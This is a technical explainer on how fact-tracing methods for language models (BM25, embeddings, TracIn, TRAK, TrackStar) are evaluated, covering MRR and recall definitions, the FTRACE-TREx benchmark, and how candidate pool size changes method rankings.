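# Fact-tracing evaluation: small candidate pools versus the full pretraining corpus

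## What fact tracing is and how it is scored

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples that led a language model to state a given fact. It is part of training data attribution (TDA), the wider field of methods that score training examples by how much they contributed to a model's output. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues posed the task and built the first quantitative test for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They wanted developers to be able to check a model's claims, some of which are false, by finding the text behind them.

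Published tests disagree about which methods trace facts well. In some benchmarks, BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by weighted word overlap, beat methods that use the model itself, but in another it trailed them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that these benchmarks differ in training corpus, queries and task, so nobody can tell which difference caused the reversal. The design of a test therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the methods it compares.

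A query in fact tracing has two parts, a prompt and an answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA". Suppose a method has to rank three (invented) texts for that query:

- an encyclopedia sentence: "Carleton College is a liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota, USA."
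- a choir notice: "The Carleton College choir sings on Friday evening."
- a shipping notice: "We ship across the USA. USA orders take three days. USA returns are free."

Only the encyclopedia sentence states the fact. A proponent is a training example that supports a prediction, and a true proponent is one that the benchmark labels as stating the fact. The candidate pool is the set of texts that a method has to rank for a query. The choir notice and the shipping notice are distractors, which are texts in the pool that are not labeled as true proponents.

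The labels mostly cover literal statements of a fact. Akyürek and colleagues give the example that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that mentions only Honolulu. Their Wikipedia labels generally miss such indirect support, so a distractor may still have helped the model learn the fact.

### Three families of ranking method

BM25 treats each text as a bag of words and consults no model at all. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the ranking, Akyürek and colleagues score a text $z$ against a query $q$ as

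$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $N_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f(z,t)$ the count of $t$ in $z$, and $L$ the length. The logarithm rewards rare words. The fraction rewards repetition, but less and less: with $k_1=1.5$, the value Yu and colleagues use, it is 1 for one occurrence in a text of average length, about 2.2 for ten, and never more than 2.5. Imagine a million texts, of which 50 contain "Carleton" and 100,000 contain "USA". One match on "Carleton" is then worth 9.9 points and one on "USA" 2.3. The encyclopedia sentence wins, the choir notice follows 2.3 points behind, and the shipping notice comes far below both in spite of its three mentions of the answer. A sentence that gave the country as "the United States" would lose the 2.3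 points, because BM25 has no notion of synonyms.

Embedding methods turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents some of its content, and rank texts by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one). Akyürek and colleagues took the vectors from the language model itself, averaging one layer's output over the words of the text. The lowest layer, which turns words into vectors before any further processing, worked best, and they infer that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity. Chang and colleagues instead used Gecko, a separate text-embedding model from Google. Gecko can match "United States" to "USA", but like BM25 it uses nothing from the model whose answer is under study.

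Gradient-based methods compare the parameter changes that a training text and the query call for. Training lowers a loss $L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct next words a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter changes. One training step on $z$ moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ against this gradient, and to a first approximation the loss on the query then falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. That gives the simplest score:

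$$s_{\text{dot}}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)$$

The score is high when a training step on the text would also make the query's answer more probable.

$$s_{\text{IF}}(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This is the influence function, written so that helpful texts score high. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and its inverse $H^{-1}$ gives less weight to parameter directions in which that loss curves steeply.

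$$s_{\cos}(z,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)}{\lVert\nabla L(q)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

Unit normalization scales both gradients to length one, so that long or unusual documents do not dominate the ranking.

A toy case with two parameters shows why the last correction, unit normalization, matters. The query's gradient is (1, 0), an encyclopedia sentence's is (3, 1), and that of a long web page full of shipping notices is (6, 20). The dot products with the query are 3 for the sentence and 6 for the web page, so the web page ranks first. The cosines are 0.95 and 0.29, so the encyclopedia sentence ranks first after normalization. Chang and colleagues found that without unit normalization, their method often returned long, irrelevant passages.

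The Hessian poses a problem of cost. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, which for a model with 8 billion parameters means $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, and every usable method replaces it with something smaller. Four named variants recur in the literature:

- TracIn drops the Hessian and adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Akyürek and colleagues apply the name to a version with unit normalization, so two studies that both report "TracIn" may have computed different things.
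- EK-FAC keeps the inverse Hessian but approximates it one layer at a time, in a factored form that is cheap to invert.
- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shrinks each gradient by a random projection, builds a stand-in for the Hessian from the shrunken gradients and averages over several trained models. It has no unit normalization.
- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, divides each gradient by the optimizer's running estimate of its usual size, projects it down to 65,536 numbers, applies a Hessian approximation and then normalizes. The approximation also draws on gradients from the queries themselves, so that components common to all of them, such as those due to the wording of the prompt template, count for less.

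All four share a weakness called saturation. The better a model already predicts a fact, the less its gradients help trace where the fact came from. Yu and colleagues write the gradient of the ordinary training loss for one word as $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. The factor $(1-p)$ is 0.5 when $p=0.5$ and only 0.01 when $p=0.99$.

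### Two measures of a ranking

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes, for each query, 1 divided by the rank of the first true proponent, and averages the results over the queries. Recall@10, as Chang and colleagues define it, is the share of queries for which at least one true proponent appears in the top ten. Here are three of their queries with invented ranks:

| Query | Rank of first true proponent | 1 / rank | In the top 10? |
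|---|---|---|---|
| Carleton College, country: USA | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| Cadillac, city of origin: Detroit | 4 | 0.25 | yes |
| Disneyland, named after: Walt Disney | 50 | 0.02 | no |

MRR is (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.423, and Recall@10 is 2/3 = 0.667.

MRR mostly measures how often the top result is right, so it responds to different improvements than Recall@10 does. If a better method moved the Disneyland text from rank 50 to rank 10, Recall@10 would rise to 1, but MRR would rise only to 0.450. Moving the Cadillac text from rank 4 to rank 1 would raise MRR to 0.673 and leave Recall@10 unchanged.

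Definitions of recall differ widely. Akyürek and colleagues give no formula for Recall@10, but on their synthetic test they report that 99.5% of one method's top ten were true proponents and that its recall was 8.0%. Both figures can be correct only if recall there means the share of all of a query's true proponents that reach the top ten. Yu and colleagues use Recall@N, the fraction of a query's true proponents that appear in the top N, where N is the number of true proponents for that query.

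Suppose the Carleton query has two true proponents, at ranks 1 and 30, the Cadillac query has four, at ranks 4, 6, 9 and 200, and the Disneyland query has one, at rank 50. Two of the three queries have a true proponent in the top ten, which gives a score of 0.667. The share of each query's true proponents in the top ten is 1/2, 3/4 and 0, an average of 0.417. Recall@N, which sets N to the number of true proponents for each query, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 0, an average of 0.25. All three scores describe the same ranking, and all three are called recall. MRR has a single formula, but Akyürek and colleagues report it on a scale from 0 to 100 and Chang and colleagues on a scale from 0 to 1.

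### Stating a fact and teaching it

MRR and recall compare a ranking with labels that record whether a text states the fact, not whether it changed the model. Akyürek and colleagues defined fact tracing as finding the texts that taught the model a fact, but they scored it by whether the texts state the fact. Later authors have tried to distinguish the two. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding texts that entail the fact (state or imply it) and "influence" for finding texts that affect the model's prediction. Park and colleagues make the same distinction but call the search for a supporting source "fact tracing" and the search for the cause "behavior tracing".

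A text can state a fact without having taught it to the model, for example when the model had learned the fact much earlier from other text. Texts that don't state the fact can also influence the model's answer. When Chang and colleagues asked for the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top result was a passage about his birth in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a sensible guess without stating it. For the wrong answer that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top results was a page that repeated a notice about entries "only available in" various languages, including English. The repetition may have raised the model's general tendency to answer "English". The result may instead be noise, since Chang and colleagues suspect that the gradients of many faintly relevant statements can add up to a high score.

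Park and colleagues describe two more ways a model might learn a fact. It might combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", neither of which states the country of the largest pyramid. Or it might learn a language pattern, and infer that a person from Korea is Korean after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. They also removed texts from the training set and retrained the model. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy on the affected facts by nearly three times as much as removing the labelled true proponents.

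BM25 cannot measure influence, because it would return the same ranking for a model that had never seen the encyclopedia sentence. Gradient scores depend on the model, but they can be computed for any text, including text that was never in the training data. They estimate how a training step on that text would change the current model. Evidence that a text affects the model has to come from an intervention, such as retraining without it or computing the tail-patch score of Chang and colleagues, which takes less compute. That score measures how the answer's probability changes after one extra training step on the text.

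The choice of queries can also blur the difference between retrieval and tracing. Akyürek and colleagues used only facts that their model got wrong before fine-tuning (further training on new texts) and right afterwards. Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer for all 5,415 of their queries, including about 1,590 that their largest model answered wrongly. TrackStar's MRR was similar for the queries the model answered correctly (0.358) and those it answered wrongly (0.379). For the wrongly answered queries, the task is to find texts that support a fact the model does not state, which is a fair test of retrieval but an odd way to test tracing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing whole sentences that the model itself generated, and it judges methods by the change in the model's probabilities.

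### Where a method can search

Most early tests used only a few hundred chosen candidates per query because scoring took so much computation. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on GPUs to score one query against its pool. Their benchmark of Wikipedia sentences, FTRACE-TREx, therefore gives each method a small pool that always contains every true proponent. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which proposes a faster method, puts the usual pool for gradient methods at around 500 texts per query. Yu and colleagues also work at small scale, with up to 5,000 documents in their main experiments, but those documents are the entire set on which they fine-tuned the model. Every fact in them is fictitious, so the model could not have learned those facts from any other text.

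Searching a large outside collection is harder. Chang and colleagues had each method rank 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with labels for the ones that state each fact. Their model was trained on C4, a large collection of English web text, so the Wikipedia sentences were a labelled substitute for its training data. This tests whether a method can find a supporting sentence among millions of others. It cannot identify the document the model learned the fact from, since the model may never have been trained on that exact sentence.

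The full training corpus is every document the model was trained on. Chang and colleagues also searched their model's full corpus, all 365 million passages of C4, which they could do because they had trained the model themselves. When a developer keeps its training data private, an outside researcher can still run BM25 or compute gradients over a public collection, but the results are hard to interpret. The top-ranked page may be one that the developer filtered out before training. If no page in the results states the fact, the method may have failed, or the document the model learned the fact from may be missing from the collection. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know what is in the training corpus, so work at this scale depends on models they train themselves or on open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish the training text.

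## Building a small test from Wikipedia sentences

Scoring a fact-tracing method requires a model, the texts it learned from, and labels showing which facts each text states. No web-scale corpus comes with such labels, so Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sentences that other researchers had already labelled, then had each method rank a few hundred of those sentences per query. Several later studies reuse the resulting benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, some of them for retraining tests.

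### From sentences to fill-in-the-blank examples

The sentences come from *T-REx* (2018), by Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues. This dataset links the opening passages ("abstracts") of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles to Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Andorra, official language, Catalan). Software made the links by finding the names in each abstract, looking up the Wikidata facts that involve them, and treating any text that contains the right names as a statement of the fact. This shortcut, called distant supervision, produced 11 million links across 6.2 million sentences. Crowd workers then helped check the quality.

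The shortcut can link a fact to a sentence that doesn't state it. In the sample record that Elsahar and colleagues publish, the software links the fact about Andorra's official language to the first sentence of the article, where "Catalan" appears only to introduce the Catalan form of the country's name. A later sentence in the same abstract does state the official language.

Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples for each linked fact in a sentence, one with the subject blanked out and one with the object blanked out. The model learns to fill the blank, and both examples count as true proponents of the fact. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"*, which documents the released data, includes the example "The name Austroasiatic comes from the Latin words for 'south' and 'Asia', hence", followed by a blank, with "South Asia" as the answer. Its labels are Wikidata codes for two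 facts, that South Asia is part of Asia and that it lies on the continent of Asia. The sentence explains where a name comes from, and most readers wouldn't say it states either fact.

Because one sentence can state several facts, it can appear in the data many times with different blanks. An example made to teach one fact usually still contains the words that state the others. Akyürek and colleagues therefore ranked whole sentences, scoring each by the highest score that any of its blanked versions received.

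The queries come from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019 to test which facts language models have learned. LAMA covers facts from the same database and uses a template to turn each one into a sentence. The sample on the dataset card is "Paul Ehrlich used to work in", followed by a blank, with the answer "Frankfurt". This query's true proponents are all the training examples labeled with that fact.

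Akyürek and colleagues give these sizes in their table:

| | Training examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,560,453 | 31,479 |
| Distinct facts | 552,381 | 31,479 |
| Distinct relations | 488 | 41 |
| Distinct subjects | 310,197 | 29,464 |
| Distinct objects | 49,166 | 2,266 |
| Facts per example | 8.28 | 1 |
| True proponents per query, on average | – | 83 |

The queries cover about 6% of the facts in the training examples and 41 of the 488 relations. There are about 14 queries for every distinct object, so a text containing the right answer is often about a different subject.

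Other counts in the paper don't match this table. The caption gives 1 million examples and 27,000 queries, and *FASTTRACK* later repeated both figures. The released files hold 1,560,453 examples and 31,479 queries, so the table is right. The text gives three facts per example, where the table gives 8.28, and about 448,000 sentences, which the table omits. An earlier version of the paper, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), has 484,409 in the table's last row, probably the number of distinct sentences. If so, "448,000" may be a slip for 484,000, and "three" may be the number of blanked examples per sentence, about 3.2. None of this changes the ranking of methods, but the table is the better source for comparing the benchmark's size with that of a later one.

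### Choosing facts that the model had just learned

The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google with 580 million parameters that fills in blanks in a text. Before fine-tuning, it had the correct answer among its three best guesses for 24.3% of the queries. After 60,000 steps of fine-tuning on the FTRACE-TREx examples, its accuracy was 47.42%.

Akyürek and colleagues scored the methods only on queries where the correct answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its top guess afterwards. They excluded facts the model already knew, since the fine-tuning text couldn't have taught them and the labels would point to the wrong source. Saturation would also leave the gradients for those facts with little signal.

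Requiring the correct answer to move from outside the model's top three to first place excludes queries where it only moved up within the top three, but it can't exclude every fact the model partly knew. An answer ranked fourth before fine-tuning counts as unknown, even though a small change could move it to first. mT5 may have partly learned such facts already, since its pretraining data included Wikipedia. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes have been close to producing the correct answer before fine-tuning.

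Choosing queries that the model learned to answer during fine-tuning also selects for rarer facts. Queries it learned during pretraining have on average 2.5 times as many true proponents, presumably because a model learns frequently mentioned facts first. The two groups therefore differ in more than when the model learned them, and Akyürek and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores between them.

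### The four-part candidate set

For each query, every method ranked the same set of candidates, which had four parts:

- **All true proponents of the query.** Every method thus has the chance to find all the evidence.
- **The 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest.** These share many words with the query, so they test whether a method can do better than word overlap. They also make BM25's own score on the small set almost identical to its score on the full set.
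- **100 random examples with the same answer as the query.** Akyürek and colleagues had noticed that methods based on the model tend to return texts with the right answer about the wrong subject.
- **100 examples drawn at random from the whole collection.** The paper gives no separate reason for these. They presumably stand in for the ordinary, irrelevant text that makes up most of the collection.

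For the query about Paul Ehrlich, the set would contain the sentences that place him in Frankfurt, along with sentences about other people named Paul or Ehrlich, sentences about Frankfurt's airport or football club, and unrelated sentences. A set with the average 83 true proponents has at most 383 examples, fewer than the roughly 500 that *FASTTRACK* reports.

This arrangement is called reranking. Search engines similarly use a fast method to draw up a shortlist and a slower one to put it in order. Here the slow part was computing the gradients. At 15 minutes per query, the 600 queries behind each headline figure needed roughly 150 hours on GPUs. At the same speed, scoring one query against all 1.56 million examples would take about six weeks. Storing the gradients for reuse would not have helped much, because one full gradient of a 580-million-parameter model takes up about 2.3 gigabytes,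 and 1.56 million of them would fill about 3.6 million gigabytes for each checkpoint.

Random projection would have made a larger search possible by shrinking the gradients. Akyürek and colleagues rejected it because compression loses information, and they could not have told whether a poor result came from the method or the compression. They preferred exact scores on a few hundred texts to approximate scores on the whole corpus.

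### BM25 against the methods that use the model

Akyürek and colleagues averaged their results over three random samples of 200 queries. The standard deviations across the samples ranged from 0.08 to 4.40 points. They tested unit-normalized TracIn, an embedding method that uses mT5's own vectors, and the sum of the two scores, each on the model before and after fine-tuning. They also included a baseline that gives a score of 1 to every example with the same answer as the query and 0 to all others.

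| Method | MRR (0 to 100) | Recall@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 60.89 |
| TracIn + embeddings, pretrained model | 67.66 | 61.59 |
| TracIn + embeddings, fine-tuned model | 58.52 | 61.72 |
| Embeddings, pretrained model | 60.59 | 54.91 |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 64.29 | 57.89 |
| TracIn, pretrained model | 62.38 | 57.54 |
| TracIn, fine-tuned model | 48.56 | 56.02 |
| Guessing by answer | 14.50 | 10.32 |

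BM25 was better at putting a true proponent first, beating the best combination by about ten points on MRR. All the methods that use the model did far better than guessing by answer, so they were picking up more than the answer itself. On Recall@10, the combined methods scored slightly higher than BM25, but the gap was smaller than BM25's standard deviation of 2.31 points, so there was no clear winner. According to the paper's text, however, BM25 won on both measures.

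Recall@10 in this paper is the share of a query's true proponents that reach the top ten. A score of 61% therefore means most of the scored queries have few true proponents, since the top ten could hold at most 12% of 83 proponents.

A breakdown in the appendix helps to explain why BM25 won. For each method, Akyürek and colleagues computed the MRR of the first candidate with the same subject as the query, and did the same for the relation and the object. The column headings in the published version are out of order. The guess-by-answer baseline, which matches objects by design, has its score of 98 under "subject", whereas the main table of the earlier version has it under "object". With the headings corrected, the scores are:

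| Method | Same subject | Same object | Same relation | True proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.26 | 88.25 | 85.71 | 77.55 |
| TracIn, fine-tuned model | 49.16 | 99.53 | 88.74 | 48.56 |
| TracIn + embeddings, pretrained model | 69.49 | 82.03 | 79.15 | 67.66 |

Each method's score for finding a true proponent is almost the same as its score for finding the right subject, so the subject is the hard part. TracIn on the fine-tuned model put a text with the right answer first nearly every time, but that text was about the right person or place half as often. BM25 has an advantage here because the subject is usually a name, and names are rare words, which its formula weights heavily.

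One of the paper's sample queries asks who the newsreader Mishal Husain works for, and the results show the same kinds of error. All three methods ranked a correct sentence about her and the BBC first. TracIn's next two results were about a physicist and a man born in Sarawak, both named Husain. The embedding method's second result was about a BBC sitcom.

It is harder to explain why the best scores came from gradients of checkpoints that mT5's developers saved during pretraining, before the model had seen any FTRACE-TREx examples. When a text scores high on these checkpoints, it means that the text would have taught the model the fact, not that it did. TracIn did much worse on the fine-tuned model, which had learned from the examples. Akyürek and colleagues found this surprising. Saturation is one plausible cause, but it can't fully explain the result, because for facts that the model had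 learned in pretraining, TracIn scored higher on the fine-tuned model (64.18) than on the pretrained one (54.45). In both cases, TracIn did better on checkpoints from the stage of training that had not taught the fact, which is the reverse of what a method for tracing the source of knowledge should do.

The choice of queries also mattered. The earlier version of the paper reported its main result on facts learned in pretraining, where the best TDA combination scored 54.78 and BM25 scored 77.75, a gap of 23 points. Adding TracIn's scores to BM25's gave 79.65 on that test, so TracIn contributed little beyond word overlap. The published version reports facts learned in fine-tuning, where the gap is ten points and BM25's score is almost the same.

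TracIn's scores also depended heavily on implementation details. On the pretrained model, removing unit normalization lowered its MRR by 32.90 points, more than three times BM25's lead. Including the marker that ends each answer lowered it by 24.77 points, and skipping a correction for the optimizer, which rescales each parameter's gradient before taking a step, lowered it by 7.20. Akyürek and colleagues reported the best configuration they found for each model-based method but ran BM25 with its default settings. This favored the model-based methods, which makes BM25's win more convincing. Someone who used TracIn without this tuning would probably have got a much worse result than the table suggests.

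### The authors' caveats

Akyürek and colleagues tested only one model, and they warn that results could differ for models with another architecture or other training data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, partly checks this. It rewrites the FTRACE prompts for models that predict the next word, because the fill-in-the-blank format doesn't suit them, and has each method rank 6,708 texts for 285 facts. With Pythia-1B, BM25 had an MRR of 0.680, and the best method that used the model had 0.350. With Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 had 0.797, embeddings had 0.547, and the cosine between gradients had 0.265.

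BM25's lead is therefore not limited to mT5. It is unclear why the lead grew, because the model, the wording of the queries and the pool all changed together. Even the two DATE-LM runs differ in more than the model. BM25 does not use a model, so its score should have been the same in both runs unless the researchers split the text into words differently or used different queries.

The second caveat is that software made most of the labels, and some are wrong. The paper's samples include the query "Kenneth Leighton plays", with the answer "piano". The sentence labeled "true", which BM25 ranked first, says that Leighton, a composer, wrote a piece *for* piano.

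Errors of this kind may favour BM25, because distant supervision labels a text by the names that appear in it and BM25 ranks texts by the words they contain. Names in the benchmark also vary little. Each subject and object has an average of 1.32 different forms. In the earlier version of their paper, Akyürek and colleagues cited that figure as evidence that keyword matching alone could not solve the benchmark. In the published version, they accept that the overlap in wording can favour methods like BM25, and they built a synthetic version of the benchmark partly to reduce that overlap.

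Finally, the scores are upper bounds. The candidate set contains every true proponent but only a small part of the other text, so a method can rank a true proponent higher there than in a search of all 1.56 million examples, but never lower. Akyürek and colleagues accepted this because the smaller set let them compare exact gradients across many layers, checkpoints and settings of a 580-million-parameter model, at a time when the alternative was a few hand-picked examples or a much smaller model. By 2024, Chang and colleagues could run a gradient-based method over a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without a shortlist, although they had to compress the gradients.

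## Choosing the size of the candidate pool

Akyürek and colleagues had each method pick out the true proponents from 300 distractors per query. Chang and colleagues had each method search 19.6 million sentences, about 65,000 times as many. A larger pool makes the task harder, but some methods' scores drop far more than others', so the best method in a small pool may not be the best in a large one. However, a method that does poorly in a small pool will also do poorly on the whole collection.

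### What a score in a small pool proves

The MRR in the pool is an upper bound on the MRR over the whole collection, because the pool contains every true proponent and adding other texts can lower a proponent's rank but never raise it. The same is true of every version of recall described earlier.

BM25 is a special case because Akyürek and colleagues put its 100 highest-ranked texts into every pool. If BM25 ranks the first true proponent 40th in the whole collection, the 39 texts above it are also in the pool, so it ranks 40th there too. If BM25 ranks it 5,000th, it ranks 101st or lower in the pool. Its reciprocal rank there is at most 1/101, or 0.0099, and the true value is a little smaller. Akyürek and colleagues call their BM25 results exact. Recall@10 is exact because the pool contains BM25's entire top ten, and MRR is exact to within 0.0099.

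It follows that a method that clearly loses to BM25 in the pool also loses over the whole collection. For a method $M$ that trails BM25 by more than 0.0099,

$$\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(M)\;\le\;\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(M)\;<\;\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(\text{BM25})-0.0099\;<\;\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(\text{BM25})$$

The best combination of TracIn and embeddings trailed BM25 by 0.099 in the pool, ten times the required margin. That margin may be too small, because the 100 texts may be blanked examples rather than distinct sentences. BM25 gives nearly the same score to every blanked version of a sentence, so 100 examples might cover only about 31 sentences. The margin would then be 1/32, or 0.031, which is still only about a third of the gap.

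The argument has three limits:

- **It only works against BM25.** BM25 faces its own strongest competitors in the pool, while every other method faces only some of the texts that it would rank highly. If two gradient-based methods score 0.6 and 0.5 in the pool, either could be ahead over the whole collection.
- **It can't confirm a win over BM25.** On a synthetic benchmark with made-up entities, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00 in the pool and BM25 had 0.877. TracIn might still fall below 0.877 in a search of all 3.19 million examples, and Akyürek and colleagues accordingly describe its score as an upper bound. The same caution applies to the combined methods' slight lead over BM25 in Recall@10 on the Wikipedia benchmark.
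- **It only covers the collection that the pool came from.** A different collection has true proponents of its own, so scores there can be higher. BM25's MRR, for example, was higher over the 365 million passages of C4 (0.687) than over the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences (0.592).

### How a larger pool can reverse the order of two methods

A simple model shows how a method can lead in a small pool and lose in a large one. Suppose a query has one true proponent and $N$ distractors, and each distractor independently outscores the proponent with probability $p$. If $K$ distractors outscore it, its rank is $K+1$, and the expected reciprocal rank is

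$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\right]=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}=\frac{1-(1-p)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,p}$$

The second step uses the identity $\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{N}{k}=\frac{1}{N+1}\binom{N+1}{k+1}$, which turns the sum into the probability of at least one success in $N+1$ trials, divided by $(N+1)p$. When $p=0$, the proponent always ranks first, so the value is 1.

Now compare two invented methods. Method A is decent on every query, with $p=0.001$. Method B is perfect on half the queries ($p=0$) and poor on the rest ($p=0.05$). Their expected MRRs are:

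| Distractors per query | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 19.6 million | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

A scores much higher than B with 300 distractors, but B overtakes it at about 1,560, and A's score is close to zero with 19.6 million. For a typical query, A ranks an expected 0.3 distractors above the proponent in the smallest pool and 19,600 in the largest. B's score barely changes because, for half of the queries, it ranks the proponent above every distractor whatever the pool size.

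A score over millions of texts depends mostly on how many queries have a $p$ close to zero, which is hard to measure with a small pool. For example, two methods with $p=10^{-5}$ and $p=10^{-6}$ on every query would both score above 0.998 with 300 distractors, but 0.005 and 0.051 with 19.6 million.

Recommender-system researchers have met the same problem. To test a system that ranks a large catalogue, they often had it rank each relevant item against a small random sample of other items. Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that the resulting scores can put two systems in the wrong order, even when averaged over many samples. They also showed that as the sample shrinks, all the usual measures come to depend on the same quantity, the probability that a relevant item outscores a random one. Likewise, with one distractor the formula above reduces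 to $1-p/2$, so only the average $p$ matters. That average is 0.001 for A and 0.025 for B, which is why A looks better in small pools. Krichene and Rendle advised against sampling where possible and offered corrections for when it is unavoidable.

Neither the formula nor corrections of this kind carry over directly to the Wikipedia benchmark, because its distractors aren't a random sample. Akyürek and colleagues chose 200 of the 300 for being hard. A value of $p$ estimated from such a pool is too high for the whole collection, which makes forecasts based on it too pessimistic. If the pool already contains every text that can outscore a proponent, enlarging it doesn't make the results worse, as with BM25. The errors aren't independent either. *FASTTRACK* reports that embedding methods give similar texts similar scores, so wrong results come in groups. The upper bound still holds, since it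 assumes only that the pool is part of the collection and contains every true proponent.

### TRAK's collapse

TRAK's score dropped most sharply when the candidate pool grew. Park and colleagues tested it on the Wikipedia benchmark with 300 distractors per query, using mT5-small (300 million parameters). TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, against 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Chang and colleagues replicated this small setting and got a similar MRR of 0.401. When they ran TRAK over all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001. Its Recall@10 was also 0.001, so it put a true proponent in the top ten for only a handful of the 5,415 queries.

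A fall of this size seems unsurprising given the formula. With 300 random distractors, an MRR of 0.401 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.0074 if all queries are equally hard. Such a method ranks the proponent above 99.3% of other texts, but among 19.6 million sentences, about 145,000 would still rank above it.

It is less clear that the size of the pool alone caused the fall. Chang and colleagues don't say which model, queries or texts they used for the small run. If they kept their own 8-billion-parameter model and simply cut the pool to 300 distractors, the two scores differ only in pool size. If they reran the published experiment, several other things changed too:

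- **The model.** The published test used a small model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own sentences, while the large search used a model trained on web text.
- **The queries.** The published test used fill-in-the-blank questions that the model had just learned to answer. The large search used prompts that end in a colon, for facts sampled to cover both rare and common ones, whether or not the model knew them.
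- **The number of true proponents.** The Wikipedia benchmark has an average of 83 blanked examples per query, and the large search has 2.5 sentences per fact. With fewer proponents, a method has fewer chances to place one near the top.

The comparisons in the paper's appendix all use the full 19.6 million sentences, so they don't answer this question. The appendix does give a possible explanation for why TRAK failed on the full set.

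TRAK uses the gradient of the margin, $\log[P/(1-P)]$, rather than the gradient of the training loss. Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token. Apart from its sign, a token's margin gradient equals its loss gradient divided by $1-P$, so a token predicted with $P=0.999$ has a margin gradient 1,000 times as large as its loss gradient. TRAK multiplies by $1-P$ to undo this scaling, but it does so only once per text, using the average $P$ over all the tokens.

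If a model predicts the three words of a text with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999, dividing by $1-P$ multiplies their loss gradients by 2, 10 and 1,000. The average probability is 0.80, so TRAK's correction multiplies all three factors by 0.20, leaving 0.4, 2 and 200. The easiest word to predict then has 500 times the weight of the hardest, although it probably carries the least information about any fact. Correcting each word separately would return all three factors to 1. For the sentences Chang and colleagues ranked, TRAK's correction varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 from text to text, so it changed almost nothing.

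Correcting each word separately raised MRR from 0.001 to 0.122 and Recall@10 from 0.001 to 0.194. After that correction, the choice between margin and loss gradients hardly mattered. With unit normalization and the other usual corrections added, margin gradients scored 0.293 and loss gradients 0.295.

A small pool can almost completely hide the second fault in their diagnosis, the lack of unit normalization. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 has such a large gradient that it outscores every true proponent, whatever the query. A pool of 300 random distractors contains no such sentence 97% of the time. The full collection contains 1,960 of them, so the MRR can't exceed 1/1,961, or about 0.0005.

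The published figures also contain a reversal like the one between methods A and B. With 300 distractors, Park and colleagues found that TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. Over 19.6 million sentences, TRAK scored 0.001 and the plain gradient dot product scored 0.064. Chang and colleagues describe the dot product as close to the original TracIn with a single checkpoint. The two comparisons used different models and texts, so pool size may not be the only reason for the reversal. Even at the same pool size, TracIn scored 0.09 in the test by Park and colleagues and between 0.49 and 0.62 in the original study, though Park and colleagues warn against comparing these scores because the models differ.

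### Ranking all 19.6 million sentences

Chang and colleagues built up TrackStar one correction at a time and scored each version over the whole collection with their 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, "optimizer correction" means dividing each parameter's gradient by the training algorithm's estimate of its usual size.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.794 |
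| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| TrackStar (unit normalization, optimizer correction, Hessian adjusted to the queries) | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| Unit normalization and optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.413 |
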